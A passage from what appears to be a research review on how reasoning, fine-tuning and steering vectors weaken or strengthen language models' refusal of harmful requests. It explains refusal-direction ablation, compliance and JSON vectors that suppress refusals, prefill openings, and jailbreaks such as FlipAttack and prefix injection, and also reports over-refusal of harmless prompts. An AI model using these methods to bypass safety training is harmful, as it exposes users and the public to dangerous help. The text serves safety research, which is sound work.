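These findings conflict less with Yamaguchi and colleagues' than they seem to. A prediction can be good overall and still fail on some requests, and Yamaguchi and colleagues looked closely at the requests where it would fail. They too found that the outcome usually formed within the first few sentences in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though it formed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. The text route probably matters for a minority of requests near the refusal threshold. If many of those requests are harmful, that is enough to change an attack success rate by tens of percentage points.

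Ri and colleagues tested defences that insert text into a model's reasoning, including one that places a short safety reminder at the start. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the reminder cut the attack success rate from 70.6% to 30.7% on a deliberately hard set of harmful prompts. It also raised the false refusal rate from 21.2% to 49.1%. Because the model refused both harmful and harmless prompts more often, the change looks like a lower threshold for refusal rather than better judgement of harm.

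### When more reasoning weakens refusal

Some models refuse less when they reason. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models' answers to harmful requests with thinking mode on and off. GPT-4.1 graded the answers on a five-point scale. With thinking on, the share graded 3 or worse rose from 9.8% to 15.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 7.6% to 23.1% in Qwen3-32B.

Both the presence and the kind of reasoning mattered. Yan and colleagues describe three effort-saving habits: trying to confirm a first response, relying on familiar shortcuts, and settling for partial compliance with instructions. When they inserted a sentence committing the model to one of these habits, the rate of harmful answers rose by about 10% on average across eight models.

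Turning thinking off shortens the text, but it also leaves an empty reasoning block in the model's input. Yan and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B refuses, some of its attention heads (parallel units that each weight earlier tokens differently) put much of their weight on this block. Disabling those heads weakened refusal more than disabling random ones. Part of the difference between thinking on and thinking off may therefore come from the block itself, so comparing the two is poor evidence about what happens when a vector makes reasoning somewhat shorter.

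Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, measured the effect of reasoning depth by what they call the alignment loss rate. The name is misleading. They compare a model's accuracy A on maths or logic questions with its accuracy A′ after they have altered the questions, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence, and calculate

alignment loss rate = (A − A′) / A × 100%

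In one logic question about whether somebody is an electrician, the added sentence describes tools gleaming in the moonlight. On questions like this, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. For Qwen3-14B, Wu and colleagues report a rise from 3.1% to 5.4%, but the accuracies in their table imply a rise from 2.4% to 12.4%.

The alignment loss rate measures how easily a model gets distracted from a puzzle. This is a matter of competence, so a higher rate is not evidence that the model's values have changed. Reasoning still helped on balance, since with the distracting sentence in place, Qwen3-8B answered 58.1% of the questions correctly with reasoning and 53.7% without.

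A more relevant test in the same paper used 520 harmful requests. The models refused nearly all of the plain requests, with or without reasoning. Under FlipAttack, a jailbreak that reverses the text of a request, Qwen3-8B refused 92.3% without reasoning but only 57.4% with it. Reasoning had smaller effects under other jailbreaks. With ArtPrompt, which spells out words as pictures made of characters, refusals fell from 46.4% to 40.0%. Competence may explain some of this too, since a model has to decode a reversed request before it can give a harmful answer, and reasoning helps with decoding.

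Wu and colleagues have a different explanation, attention dilution. The attention weights on all earlier tokens must sum to 1, so a long chain of thought leaves less weight for the request. If every token got the same weight, a 100-token request would have all of the weight at the start and 2.4% after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Real weights are far from equal, but the researchers did observe the request's share shrinking as the reasoning grew. To counter this, they repeated the request after the reasoning, and refusal under FlipAttack rose from 57.4% to 64.6%. Dilution may well contribute, but repeating the request reversed only about a fifth of the drop that reasoning had caused.

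### Reasoning, answers and stated values

A model's reasoning text and final answer can also differ in safety. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, gave 15 reasoning models 41,000 prompts each. Two other models scored the reasoning and the answer separately against 20 safety principles, on a scale from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation).

The reasoning scored worse than the answer in all 15 models, but the largest average gap was 0.0278 points. Most prompts produced nothing harmful at either stage, so the averages hide rare serious cases. Li and colleagues call a case a leak if the reasoning scores 4 or more on some principle and the answer does not. In one leak, GLM-Z1-9B went through types of poison and ways to mask their taste, then refused to help with a poisoning. They call the reverse case an escape. Escapes are harder to catch by reading the reasoning, because it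 looks innocent even though the answer is harmful.

Conduct covers more than refusal, and Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, studied whether reasoning brings a model's advice closer to the values it professes. For each of 4,941 personal dilemmas, GPT-4o first stated whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on ten values, such as security and tradition. It then wrote its advice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. Another model rated which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. With the three stances coded as +1, −1 and 0, the distance between statement and advice is

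D = (1/20) Σ |v − a|

summed over the ten values, where v is the stated stance and a the stance in the advice. The distance runs from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.1685 for direct advice and 0.1785 after reasoning.

This gap is very small. Multiplied by 20, the distances are 3.37 steps per dilemma without reasoning and 3.57 with it, where one step is the difference between neutral and encouraging. On average, reasoning therefore added one step of disagreement on one of the ten values in every five conversations. The scoring also treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, so GPT-4o's score could have drifted just because its advice mentioned fewer values. On a related measure of agreement, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B also did worse after reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash did better, and these differences are all unlikely to be due to chance. The results give reason to doubt the assumption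 that reasoning makes a model follow its stated values more closely, but they hardly show that it makes a model abandon those values.

### Refusal after training for other abilities

The worry that better performance might make a model less safe is older than steering. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data were harmless. According to Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), Qi's group suggested forgetting as one possible cause but did not test it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues test it in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*.

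Researchers fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 new models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, after 200 training steps on general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to explain how to rob a bank.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained linear classifiers to separate the two groups using each original model's activations, then applied the classifiers unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the gap between the groups was 97% to 113% of its original size in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap in the models with weakened refusal had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size.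 The activations for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the further they moved, the more often the model complied.

This is close to the clearest example in the literature of a moved refusal threshold. The activations still contain the information that a request is harmful, but the model starts its answer from a different state. The result doesn't rule out value drift, because a classifier shows what the activations contain, not what the model uses, and the study did not test honesty or moral choices.

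Training on reasoning seems to be less harmful than training on general instructions. The two main studies appear to disagree about this, mostly because one reports a count and the other an average. Cao and colleagues found that training on the school maths problems of GSM8K weakened refusal in only one of eight models. Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K and report that harmful answers rose by about 5 points on average. The rises were 11 and 14 points in two related models from Mistral, while four other models changed by less than 1 point. Two of these eight models would meet Cao and colleagues' threshold of 10 points.

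To test the effect of the text itself, Yan and colleagues took a version of GSM8K with longer worked solutions and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them twice, once to include the three effort-saving habits and once to remove them. The two sets were similar in length. Training on the solutions with the habits raised the rate of harmful answers in all eight models, by 21 to 22 points in three of them. Training on the cleaned solutions lowered the rate in five models but raised it by 29 points in Mixtral-8x7B. Neither set concerned harmful requests, so the style of the arithmetic solutions had affected refusal.

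### Whether shorter reasoning is safer

If long reasoning dilutes attention and talks models into compliance, shortening it should help. If the reasoning is where a model notices harm, shortening should hurt. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested several ways of compressing chains of thought and found examples of both. The table gives the average length of the reasoning on 400 harmful requests and the share of responses that a safety classifier judged safe:

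| Model | Method | Tokens of reasoning | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 682 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Training to a length target (L1-Exact) | 553 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Removing tokens (TokenSkip) | 500 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction to be concise | 880 | 63.0 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | None | 1,378 | 71.5 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Averaging weights with another model | 224 | 75.2 |
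| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | A different way of merging weights (TIES) | 439 | 64.0 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Training on preferences for short, good answers | 376 | 82.2 |

Reasoning length explains little of the change in safety. TokenSkip shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning more than L1-Exact did but reduced its safety only a third as much. The instruction to be concise lengthened the reasoning on harmful requests, yet the responses still became less safe. In the other model, two methods each left roughly 400 tokens of reasoning, but one made the model safer and the other made it less safe.

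The L1-Exact result doesn't look like a general decline in values either. Refusal fell by 10 points, but the model correctly identified more of the questions that the provided text couldn't answer (79.0%, up from 75.8%). None of these methods steers hidden states, and most of them change the weights, so the losses may come from the training rather than the shorter reasoning.

Longer reasoning helps when the harm is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models had to infer a harmful purpose from information scattered through a long document. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. A plain request for bomb instructions needs no such inference, so extra reasoning adds little there and can make responses less safe.

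Reasoning also seems to make models more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty costs money, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a teammate's work. Open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters recommended the honest option more often after reasoning, and generally did so more often as the reasoning grew from 1 sentence to 64. Gemini 3 Flash also recommended honesty more often after reasoning, but the length of the reasoning made almost no difference.

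The arguments in the text don't fully explain this. Another model that read the reasoning up to the decision identified 97% of the cases that ended in an honest recommendation, but did no better than chance on those that ended in a deceptive one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are less stable, since small random noise in the activations also overturned them more often than honest ones. If so, disturbances that weaken refusal, such as Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors, won't necessarily make a model less honest.

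The findings conflict partly because the studies test different behaviors: spotting a hidden purpose, resisting a disguised request, refusing an obvious one, or recommending honesty when it has a downside. The models also differ. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more and their three other models comply more, and GPT-OSS-20B is the one whose developer trained it to reason about safety rules. Many of the studies also count only harmful answers. In Ri and colleagues' results, refusals of harmless requests usually rose when harmful answers fell, so a method can look safer merely because it makes the model refuse more.

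When a steering vector removes part of a model's reasoning, the kind of reasoning removed probably matters more than the amount. Vitenko's vector suppresses the model's checks, so the model sticks with its first idea. This resembles the confirmation-seeking that made Yan and colleagues' models more compliant. A vector that cut only repetition should be safer. Ri and colleagues, however, found that most second thoughts about safety change nothing, so removing them would usually be harmless. But the minority that had a significant effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction their text supported, and a vector that suppresses doubt would remove those too.

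## Overlap between steering vectors and the refusal direction

An intervention can also change refusal without going through the reasoning text. A vector built for another trait may point partly along or against the refusal direction. Adding it then pushes activations towards refusing or complying, whatever the request.

### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues began with 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. A chat model's template adds the same tokens after every instruction. The researchers recorded the activations at those tokens, where the model has read the whole request but has not started its answer. They then computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer for each of these tokens.

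With 32 layers and five template tokens, this gives 160 candidates. The researchers tested each one on another 32 instructions of each kind. They wanted a vector whose ablation stops the model from refusing harmful requests, whose addition makes it refuse harmless ones, and which changes little else. Li and colleagues, who used the same procedure in a safety audit of steering vectors, discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers and any whose ablation changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of 0.1 or more. From the rest, they chose the candidate whose ablation left the fewest refusals of harmful requests. Below, r is the chosen vector scaled to length 1.

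Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 chat models they tried, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, but it did not control refusal equally well in all of them. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, Qwen 7B had an attack success rate of 7.0%. Editing its weights so that it could not write along r raised the rate to 79.2%. With the same edit, Llama-2 7B had a rate of 79.9% without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. With that prompt, most of Llama's refusals could survive without r, which is an early hint that refusal does not depend on one direction alone.

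The name "refusal direction" is also slightly misleading. Since the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, r can mix recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. The selection step favours candidates that control refusal, but it does not separate the two.

### How an unrelated vector shifts refusal

The component of an activation h along r is the dot product r·h. Adding αv to the activation changes this component to

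r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(v·r)

so the shift is α(v·r). Because r has length 1, v·r is the length of v times the cosine between the two vectors. Take a steering vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.2 to r. Its dot product with r is −2, and at a strength of 1.5 it shifts every activation by −3 along the refusal direction.

The effect of a −3 shift depends on how far the request was from being answered. Suppose a model refuses anything above 6 on this scale, and plain harmful requests score 12. Steering lowers them to 9, and the model still refuses. If a jailbreak has already lowered a request to 8, steering lowers it to 5 and the model complies. Real models have no such sharp threshold, but the example shows why the same vector could have little effect on plain requests and a large effect on disguised ones. Steering should also reduce false refusals, because it moves harmless requests from just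 above the threshold to below it.

A cosine of −0.2 would hardly ever arise by chance, even though it looks small. Activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large typically has a magnitude of around 1/√4096, or 0.016.

### Nine vectors in six models

Li and colleagues built nine steering vectors from pairs of multiple-choice answers. The vectors targeted traits such as sycophancy, self-awareness, openness, hallucination and opposition to LGBTQ rights, and none targeted refusal. The researchers added the vectors, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, to Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

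Each model received 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set in three forms. The first was the plain request. The second, prefix injection, told the model to begin its answer with a given sentence that promised the harmful content. The third, refusal suppression, forbade apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot". GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful, and the researchers excluded incomprehensible answers from the count.

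Depending on the vector and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. On plain requests the change was usually under 15 points, consistent with the arithmetic above. In one exception, steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised its attack success rate on plain requests from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with a simple attack.

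The effect was hard to predict from the trait. Sycophancy and openness generally made the models easier to jailbreak, as one would guess of a more agreeable model. But steering towards coordination with other AIs or towards anti-LGBTQ opinions made them harder to jailbreak. The anti-LGBTQ result may stem from how researchers compute r, since a vector towards hostile opinions could move activations towards those of harmful text and so make the model refuse more. Negative strengths roughly reversed all these effects.

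False refusals changed as they would if the vectors had shifted the models' refusal threshold. The self-awareness vector, which let more harmful requests through, also made the Qwen models refuse fewer harmless ones as its strength rose. The anti-LGBTQ vector made them refuse more requests of both kinds, including many more harmless ones. The audit did not test honesty or moral choices, so it can't rule out a wider change.

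The audit is also little help in assessing general damage. Li and colleagues conclude from two knowledge tests that steering left the models' abilities intact, but the results are hard to interpret. Gemma scored 22.0% on MMLU with and without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing. The four Qwen models' scores on TriviaQA, a quiz of factual questions, changed by less than a tenth of a point with every vector tested, so the steering may not have been active. Yet Qwen 7B's MMLU score rose by as much as 12.3 points. The audit did not compare the steering vectors with random vectors of the same length.

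### Predicting the effect from the cosine

To test whether overlap explains these results, Li and colleagues first reduced each vector's effect to one number, the average change in attack success rate per unit of strength:

slope = (ASR at 1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

Then, for each model, they fitted a straight line through the nine vectors:

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ × cos(v, r)

The fit was close in five of the six models under prefix injection, the setting in the paper's main text. R² was between 0.85 and 0.91 in those five, so the cosine accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors. In Qwen 3B, it accounted for 2%.

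In Qwen 14B, γ₁ was −180.71. If one vector's cosine with r is 0.1 lower than another's, the line predicts that the attack success rate rises 18 points faster per unit of strength with the first vector, a difference of 54 points over the range from −1.5 to 1.5. On plain requests, the same model's γ₁ was only −20.09, so the difference would be 2 points per unit and 6 over the range.

The cosine probably failed in Qwen 3B under prefix injection because steering changed the attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average, which left almost no change to predict. It did predict the change for the same model in the other two settings, with an R² of 0.66 on plain requests and 0.88 under refusal suppression.

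The regression has only nine points, however, and they are not evenly spread. Li and colleagues describe the cosines as falling into two groups, one positive and one negative. A line through two clusters can have a high R² even if it ranks the vectors within each cluster badly. The result is good evidence that the sign of the overlap matters, but weaker evidence that a cosine of −0.15 is more dangerous than one of −0.10.

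The coefficient also grew in magnitude with model size, from −125 in Qwen 7B to −193 in Qwen 32B, and Li and colleagues infer that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. This may not follow, because cosine similarity ignores vector length, and a vector twice as long shifts activations twice as far along r at the same cosine. In a follow-up paper, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) halved the steering strength used to fit their method on Qwen 14B because activations at its steering layer are larger. Longer vectors could therefore explain some of the increase in the coefficient.

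### Removing the overlap

A correlation can't show that overlap causes the change in refusal. Li and colleagues therefore removed the overlapping part from each steering vector before adding it:

v⊥ = v − (v·r)r

This removes only the steering vector's contribution along r and leaves the model's own activations alone. In the example above, the component of −2 and the shift of −3 both become 0. The remaining vector has a length of √(100 − 4), or about 9.8, down from 10.

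If overlap with r were the whole explanation, the edited vectors should leave refusal almost undisturbed. They did not. The table gives the average size of the change in attack success rate, in points, ignoring whether it went up or down, before and after the removal:

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.65 → 3.43 | 1.43 → 1.40 | 3.34 → 2.53 | 11% |
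| Llama-2 7B | 1.54 → 1.16 | 2.82 → 2.13 | 4.88 → 3.69 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.20 → 3.53 | 5.64 → 4.69 | 4.28 → 3.80 | 15% |
| Qwen 7B | 2.87 → 2.36 | 13.45 → 11.18 | 8.21 → 6.18 | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | 3.33 → 2.52 | 20.64 → 17.43 | 15.56 → 12.55 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | 2.21 → 1.80 | 12.74 → 10.21 | 17.85 → 14.49 | 19% |

Removing the component along r reduced the disturbance in every model, and by more than the component's size would suggest. If the cosines were near −0.2, the removal shortened the vectors by about 2% and cut the disturbance by around 20%. But in most models, some 75% to 85% of the disturbance remained.

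Li and Kasneci got a similar result with newer attacks. They steered three models towards three traits at a strength of 1 and averaged the attack success rate over seven kinds of prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the rate from 24.5% to 35.0%, and removing the component along r lowered it only to 33.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 1.5% to 12.5% and then fell to 10.8%. The removal worked better in Qwen2.5-14B, where the rate rose from 9.0% to 26.8% and then fell to 18.8%, which undid 45% of the rise.

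How can the cosine predict nearly all of the variation if removing the overlap undoes so little of the effect? The two results are compatible if overlap with r tends to come with something else that affects refusal. Suppose that refusal depends on r and on a second direction s, and that a steering vector changes the attack success rate by

−2(v·r) − 8(v·s)

If every vector in the sample happens to have equal components along r and s, the change is always −10(v·r). For vectors of equal length, the cosine with r then predicts the effect perfectly, yet removing the component along r leaves 80% of the effect in place. On this reading, the high R² means that r is a good marker of which vectors are dangerous, and the removal test measures how much of the effect comes from the component along r.

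Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers measured it. The regression uses the difference between the two extreme strengths, where chance changes partly cancel. The removal test averages the sizes of all changes regardless of direction, so chance changes accumulate. With 100 requests, one flipped answer shifts the result by one point, so much of the 2 or 3 points on plain requests could be noise that no edit to the vector would remove. Noise can't explain why Qwen 14B still moved by 17 points under prefix injection.

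Repeating the regression with the edited vectors and the original cosines would test this directly. If the cosines still predicted the effect, r would have to be a marker for something else. Li and colleagues do not report this test. They offer two explanations for the remaining effect, that refusal has more dimensions than r captures and that later layers rebuild the removed component.

### Refusal in several dimensions

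The evidence that refusal has several dimensions is strong. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it in small steps until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones without changing its answers to harmless requests.

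They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given a set of directions b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, they considered every mixture

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

and adjusted the set until all the mixtures controlled refusal. These mixtures form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. That does not amount to five equally strong mechanisms. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and they did so sooner in small models. Still, a steering vector can have no component at all along the averaged direction r and overlap with other parts of the cone.

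The direction also depends on what the model is refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refused request, including help with crime, hate speech, requests too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6.

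Overlaps of that size would explain why removing one direction is not enough. Let r₁ and r₂ be two refusal directions with a cosine of 0.5, and let a steering vector have a component of −2 along each. Removing the component along r₁ changes the component along r₂ to −2 − (−2 × 0.5) = −1, so half of the push against refusal along r₂ remains.

When Joad and colleagues added these directions to the models' activations, the differences largely disappeared. With each of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The directions mainly changed the style of the refusal. For example, the one from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Despite these differences in style, the directions act like a single control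 for how readily the model refuses, so a steering vector that overlaps with any of them could move the refusal threshold without changing what the model counts as harmful.

Another result from Joad and colleagues complicates the first explanation. They ablated each direction from the activations and counted how many refusals disappeared across a mixed set of requests. A direction computed from general safety prompts removed 12.5% of refusals in Qwen-7B, 14.1% in Llama-3-8B and 1.8% in Gemma-2-9B. A single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The choice of prompts to average may therefore matter more than the number of directions removed, and Li and colleagues computed r from one collection of harmful instructions.

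Li and Kasneci's work suggests the same, since removing one direction they learned by constrained ablation brought attack success close to or below the unsteered level. They also let the method remove two, four or eight dimensions from a power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B and saw no clear benefit. This can't show that refusal has only one dimension, because whatever is removed from a single fixed vector is itself a single vector, so one well-chosen direction can always remove the same component as eight. Different steering vectors might each need a different direction.

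The number of dimensions refusal has may depend on how developers train it. Many training sets begin almost every refusal with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) argues that this repetition concentrates refusal in few dimensions. He measures concentration by the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. For the first words of the training refusals, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 if all refusals start alike and 10 if ten openings are equally common. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank inside the model, and ablating the refusal direction then removed fewer refusals. One model of this size can't establish a general rule, but the result gives a reason to expect the removal test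 to turn out differently in models with different refusal training.

### Changes in later layers

Li and colleagues' other explanation is that later layers can respond to the altered activation by adding a component along r. Removing the steering vector's component along r guarantees no shift in that direction only at the layer where the researchers add the vector.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed such an effect when they ablated a refusal direction orthogonal to the averaged one. The activations' component along the averaged direction stayed the same at first, as the geometry requires, but shrank in later layers. Ablating the averaged direction had the same effect on the component along the other one. They therefore proposed a stricter test of independence, under which ablating one direction must leave the component along the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions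 passed this test. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together removed more refusals than ablating the averaged direction. These results support both explanations, since refusal has several separate parts and directions that look separate at one layer can still affect each other in later layers.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tried to locate where steering interferes with refusal. They built a vector from instructions to be a compliant assistant and added it at layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals of 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although the vector's cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, and the cosine was −0.28. Zhong and Li conclude that the vector can't work simply by cancelling the refusal direction. The cosine alone doesn't establish this, because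 they used a strength of 3, and a long enough vector produces a large shift along the refusal direction at any nonzero cosine.

Their interventions at other layers are more informative. Adding the refusal direction back at layer 14, before the compliance vector, left refusals at 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised them to 42.8%, and adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. The compliance vector therefore seems to affect how the model uses the refusal signal in its later layers, even if the signal was already present.

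Ablating the compliance direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, which Zhong and Li consider their strongest evidence. But they had just added the vector at that layer, so the ablation mostly removed what they had added. The results from later layers are better evidence. Ablating the direction at layer 22 still restored refusals to 85.9%, whereas ablating a random direction there restored none. At layer 24, ablating the compliance direction restored refusals to only 49.8%, presumably because much of the vector's influence had by then passed into other directions, as the second explanation requires. Compliance is close in meaning to not refusing, though, so a vector for brevity or self-awareness might behave differently.

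### Disturbance without overlap

In that experiment, 56.2% of the steered Llama's answers were incoherent or otherwise broken, and were neither refusals nor harmful help. The drop in refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% therefore overstates how willing the model had become to help, and a good part of the drop looks like general damage. Zhong and Li did not test adding a random vector of the same length, so the size of that part is unknown.

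General damage to the model is a third possible explanation for the effect that remains after the component along r is removed, though Li and colleagues do not discuss it. Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions weakened refusal despite having almost no overlap with r, so overlap isn't necessary to weaken refusal. Removing the component along r barely shortens a steering vector, so any damage caused by the vector's length would remain. However, the random vectors may have been much longer than those in the audit. Li and colleagues do not report how long their vectors were relative to the activations.

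Reversing a vector's sign helps to distinguish overlap from damage. If overlap is responsible, a vector that weakens refusal at a positive strength should strengthen it at a negative one, whereas damage should weaken refusal at both. Li and Kasneci tested this with AIM, a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success changed by +45.5 points at a strength of 1.5 and by −15.6 points at −1.5, which fits overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 13.8 and 19.0 points respectively, which looks more like damage. But these figures are averages over three traits, and overlap could also raise the average at both signs. If one trait's vector points along the refusal direction and another's points against it, one of them will raise attack success at each sign, while the other can't lower it much because Llama's rate was already low.

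The cosine between a steering vector and r takes little compute and is useful to anyone who wants to steer reasoning. None of the vectors in these audits was for shorter or more accurate reasoning, but the cosine can be computed the same way for any vector. A clearly negative cosine suggests that refusals will weaken, especially refusals of disguised requests. A cosine near zero offers little reassurance, because most of the disturbance in Li and colleagues' models remained after they had set the cosine to exactly zero. Geometry also predicts only modestly how side effects spread between other behaviours.

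## Refusal in the first tokens of an answer

A steering vector can also weaken refusal by changing how an answer begins. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the first few words largely determine whether the model refuses, a vector that makes "Sure" or an opening brace more likely could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, even if the vector is otherwise unrelated to safety.

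### Why the opening matters

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers then tested the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training, and supplied the first words of their answers. The Llama-2 base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully when no opening was supplied, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to give instructions.

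Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening of an answer. To test this, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the chat and base models along a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts much the same text as a model without safety training. Consistent with this, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models that refused nearly every plain harmful request refused fewer than 10% when the answer already had a short harmful opening.

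Qi and colleagues blame the training data, because people rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Training on ratings of the model's own answers doesn't solve this problem, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful text that would be rated low.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that would apply even if every word of a refusal counted equally in training. Training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. If the model gives the correct next token probability p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. At the start of a refusal, p might be 0.05, so 1 − p is 0.95. A few words later, the rest of the sentence is predictable, so p might be 0.98 and 1 − p only 0.02.

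Their theorem makes this precise. If the base model gives every token after some point a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions there stays below

C√(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the model's scores respond to its weights. When Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in two Llama base models, they rose sharply after the first positions, but they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. With ε = 0.5 the limit is simply C, which holds for any prediction at all. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case, and the measured rise is the better evidence.

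The account may fit older chat models better than the newest ones. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models to work through safety in their chain of thought. On safety prompts, the trained models keep diverging from their base models well beyond the first tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but its own training spreads the divergence over a short assessment the model writes before deciding whether to help. In models like these, a vector that changes the first word might do less harm.

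### From an opening to a harmful answer

Xiong and colleagues split the probability of an answer into two factors:

P(answer | request) = P(first k tokens | request) × P(rest | request, first k tokens)

They call the first factor the refusal gate and the second autoregressive inertia. According to the first-token account, safety training mostly shaped the gate, so an intervention only has to change the gate to produce a harmful answer.

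Suppose a model gives 98% of its probability to openings that refuse, and still refuses 10% of the time after any other opening. It refuses about 98% of the time overall. A vector that lowers the scores of the refusing openings by 5 relative to all the others divides their odds, originally 49 to 1, by e⁵, or about 148. The refusing openings then have 25% of the probability, and overall refusal drops to about 32%, although the model behaves the same as before after any given opening.

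The vector doesn't need to be related to refusal. Because the probabilities of all openings sum to 1, raising the score of an opening brace lowers the probability of every other opening, including "I cannot". A model could still refuse inside the braces, but its safety training probably contained few refusals that start with a brace.

### A compliance vector and a JSON vector

The February 2026 version of Xiong and colleagues' paper, which predates their vectors for reasoning, tests this with two vectors made entirely from harmless requests. To make the compliance vector, the researchers paired each of 100 everyday instructions, such as one to punctuate a sentence, with a compliant response and a refusal. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, to extract the direction separating the two kinds of response. They then added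 this vector, pointing towards compliance, at nine layers with a strength of 1.3.

The JSON vector makes a model answer in JSON, a data format whose objects begin with a brace. The researchers recorded activations for 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this vector u, they changed the activations at a single layer:

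h' = h + (z̄ − h·u)u

Here z̄ is the average component along u when the user asks for JSON. After the change, every activation's component along u equals z̄, whatever the user asked for.

Each vector had its intended effect on 100 test prompts. The researchers then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, first in plain form and then under an automated jailbreak. The table gives percentages without and with steering:

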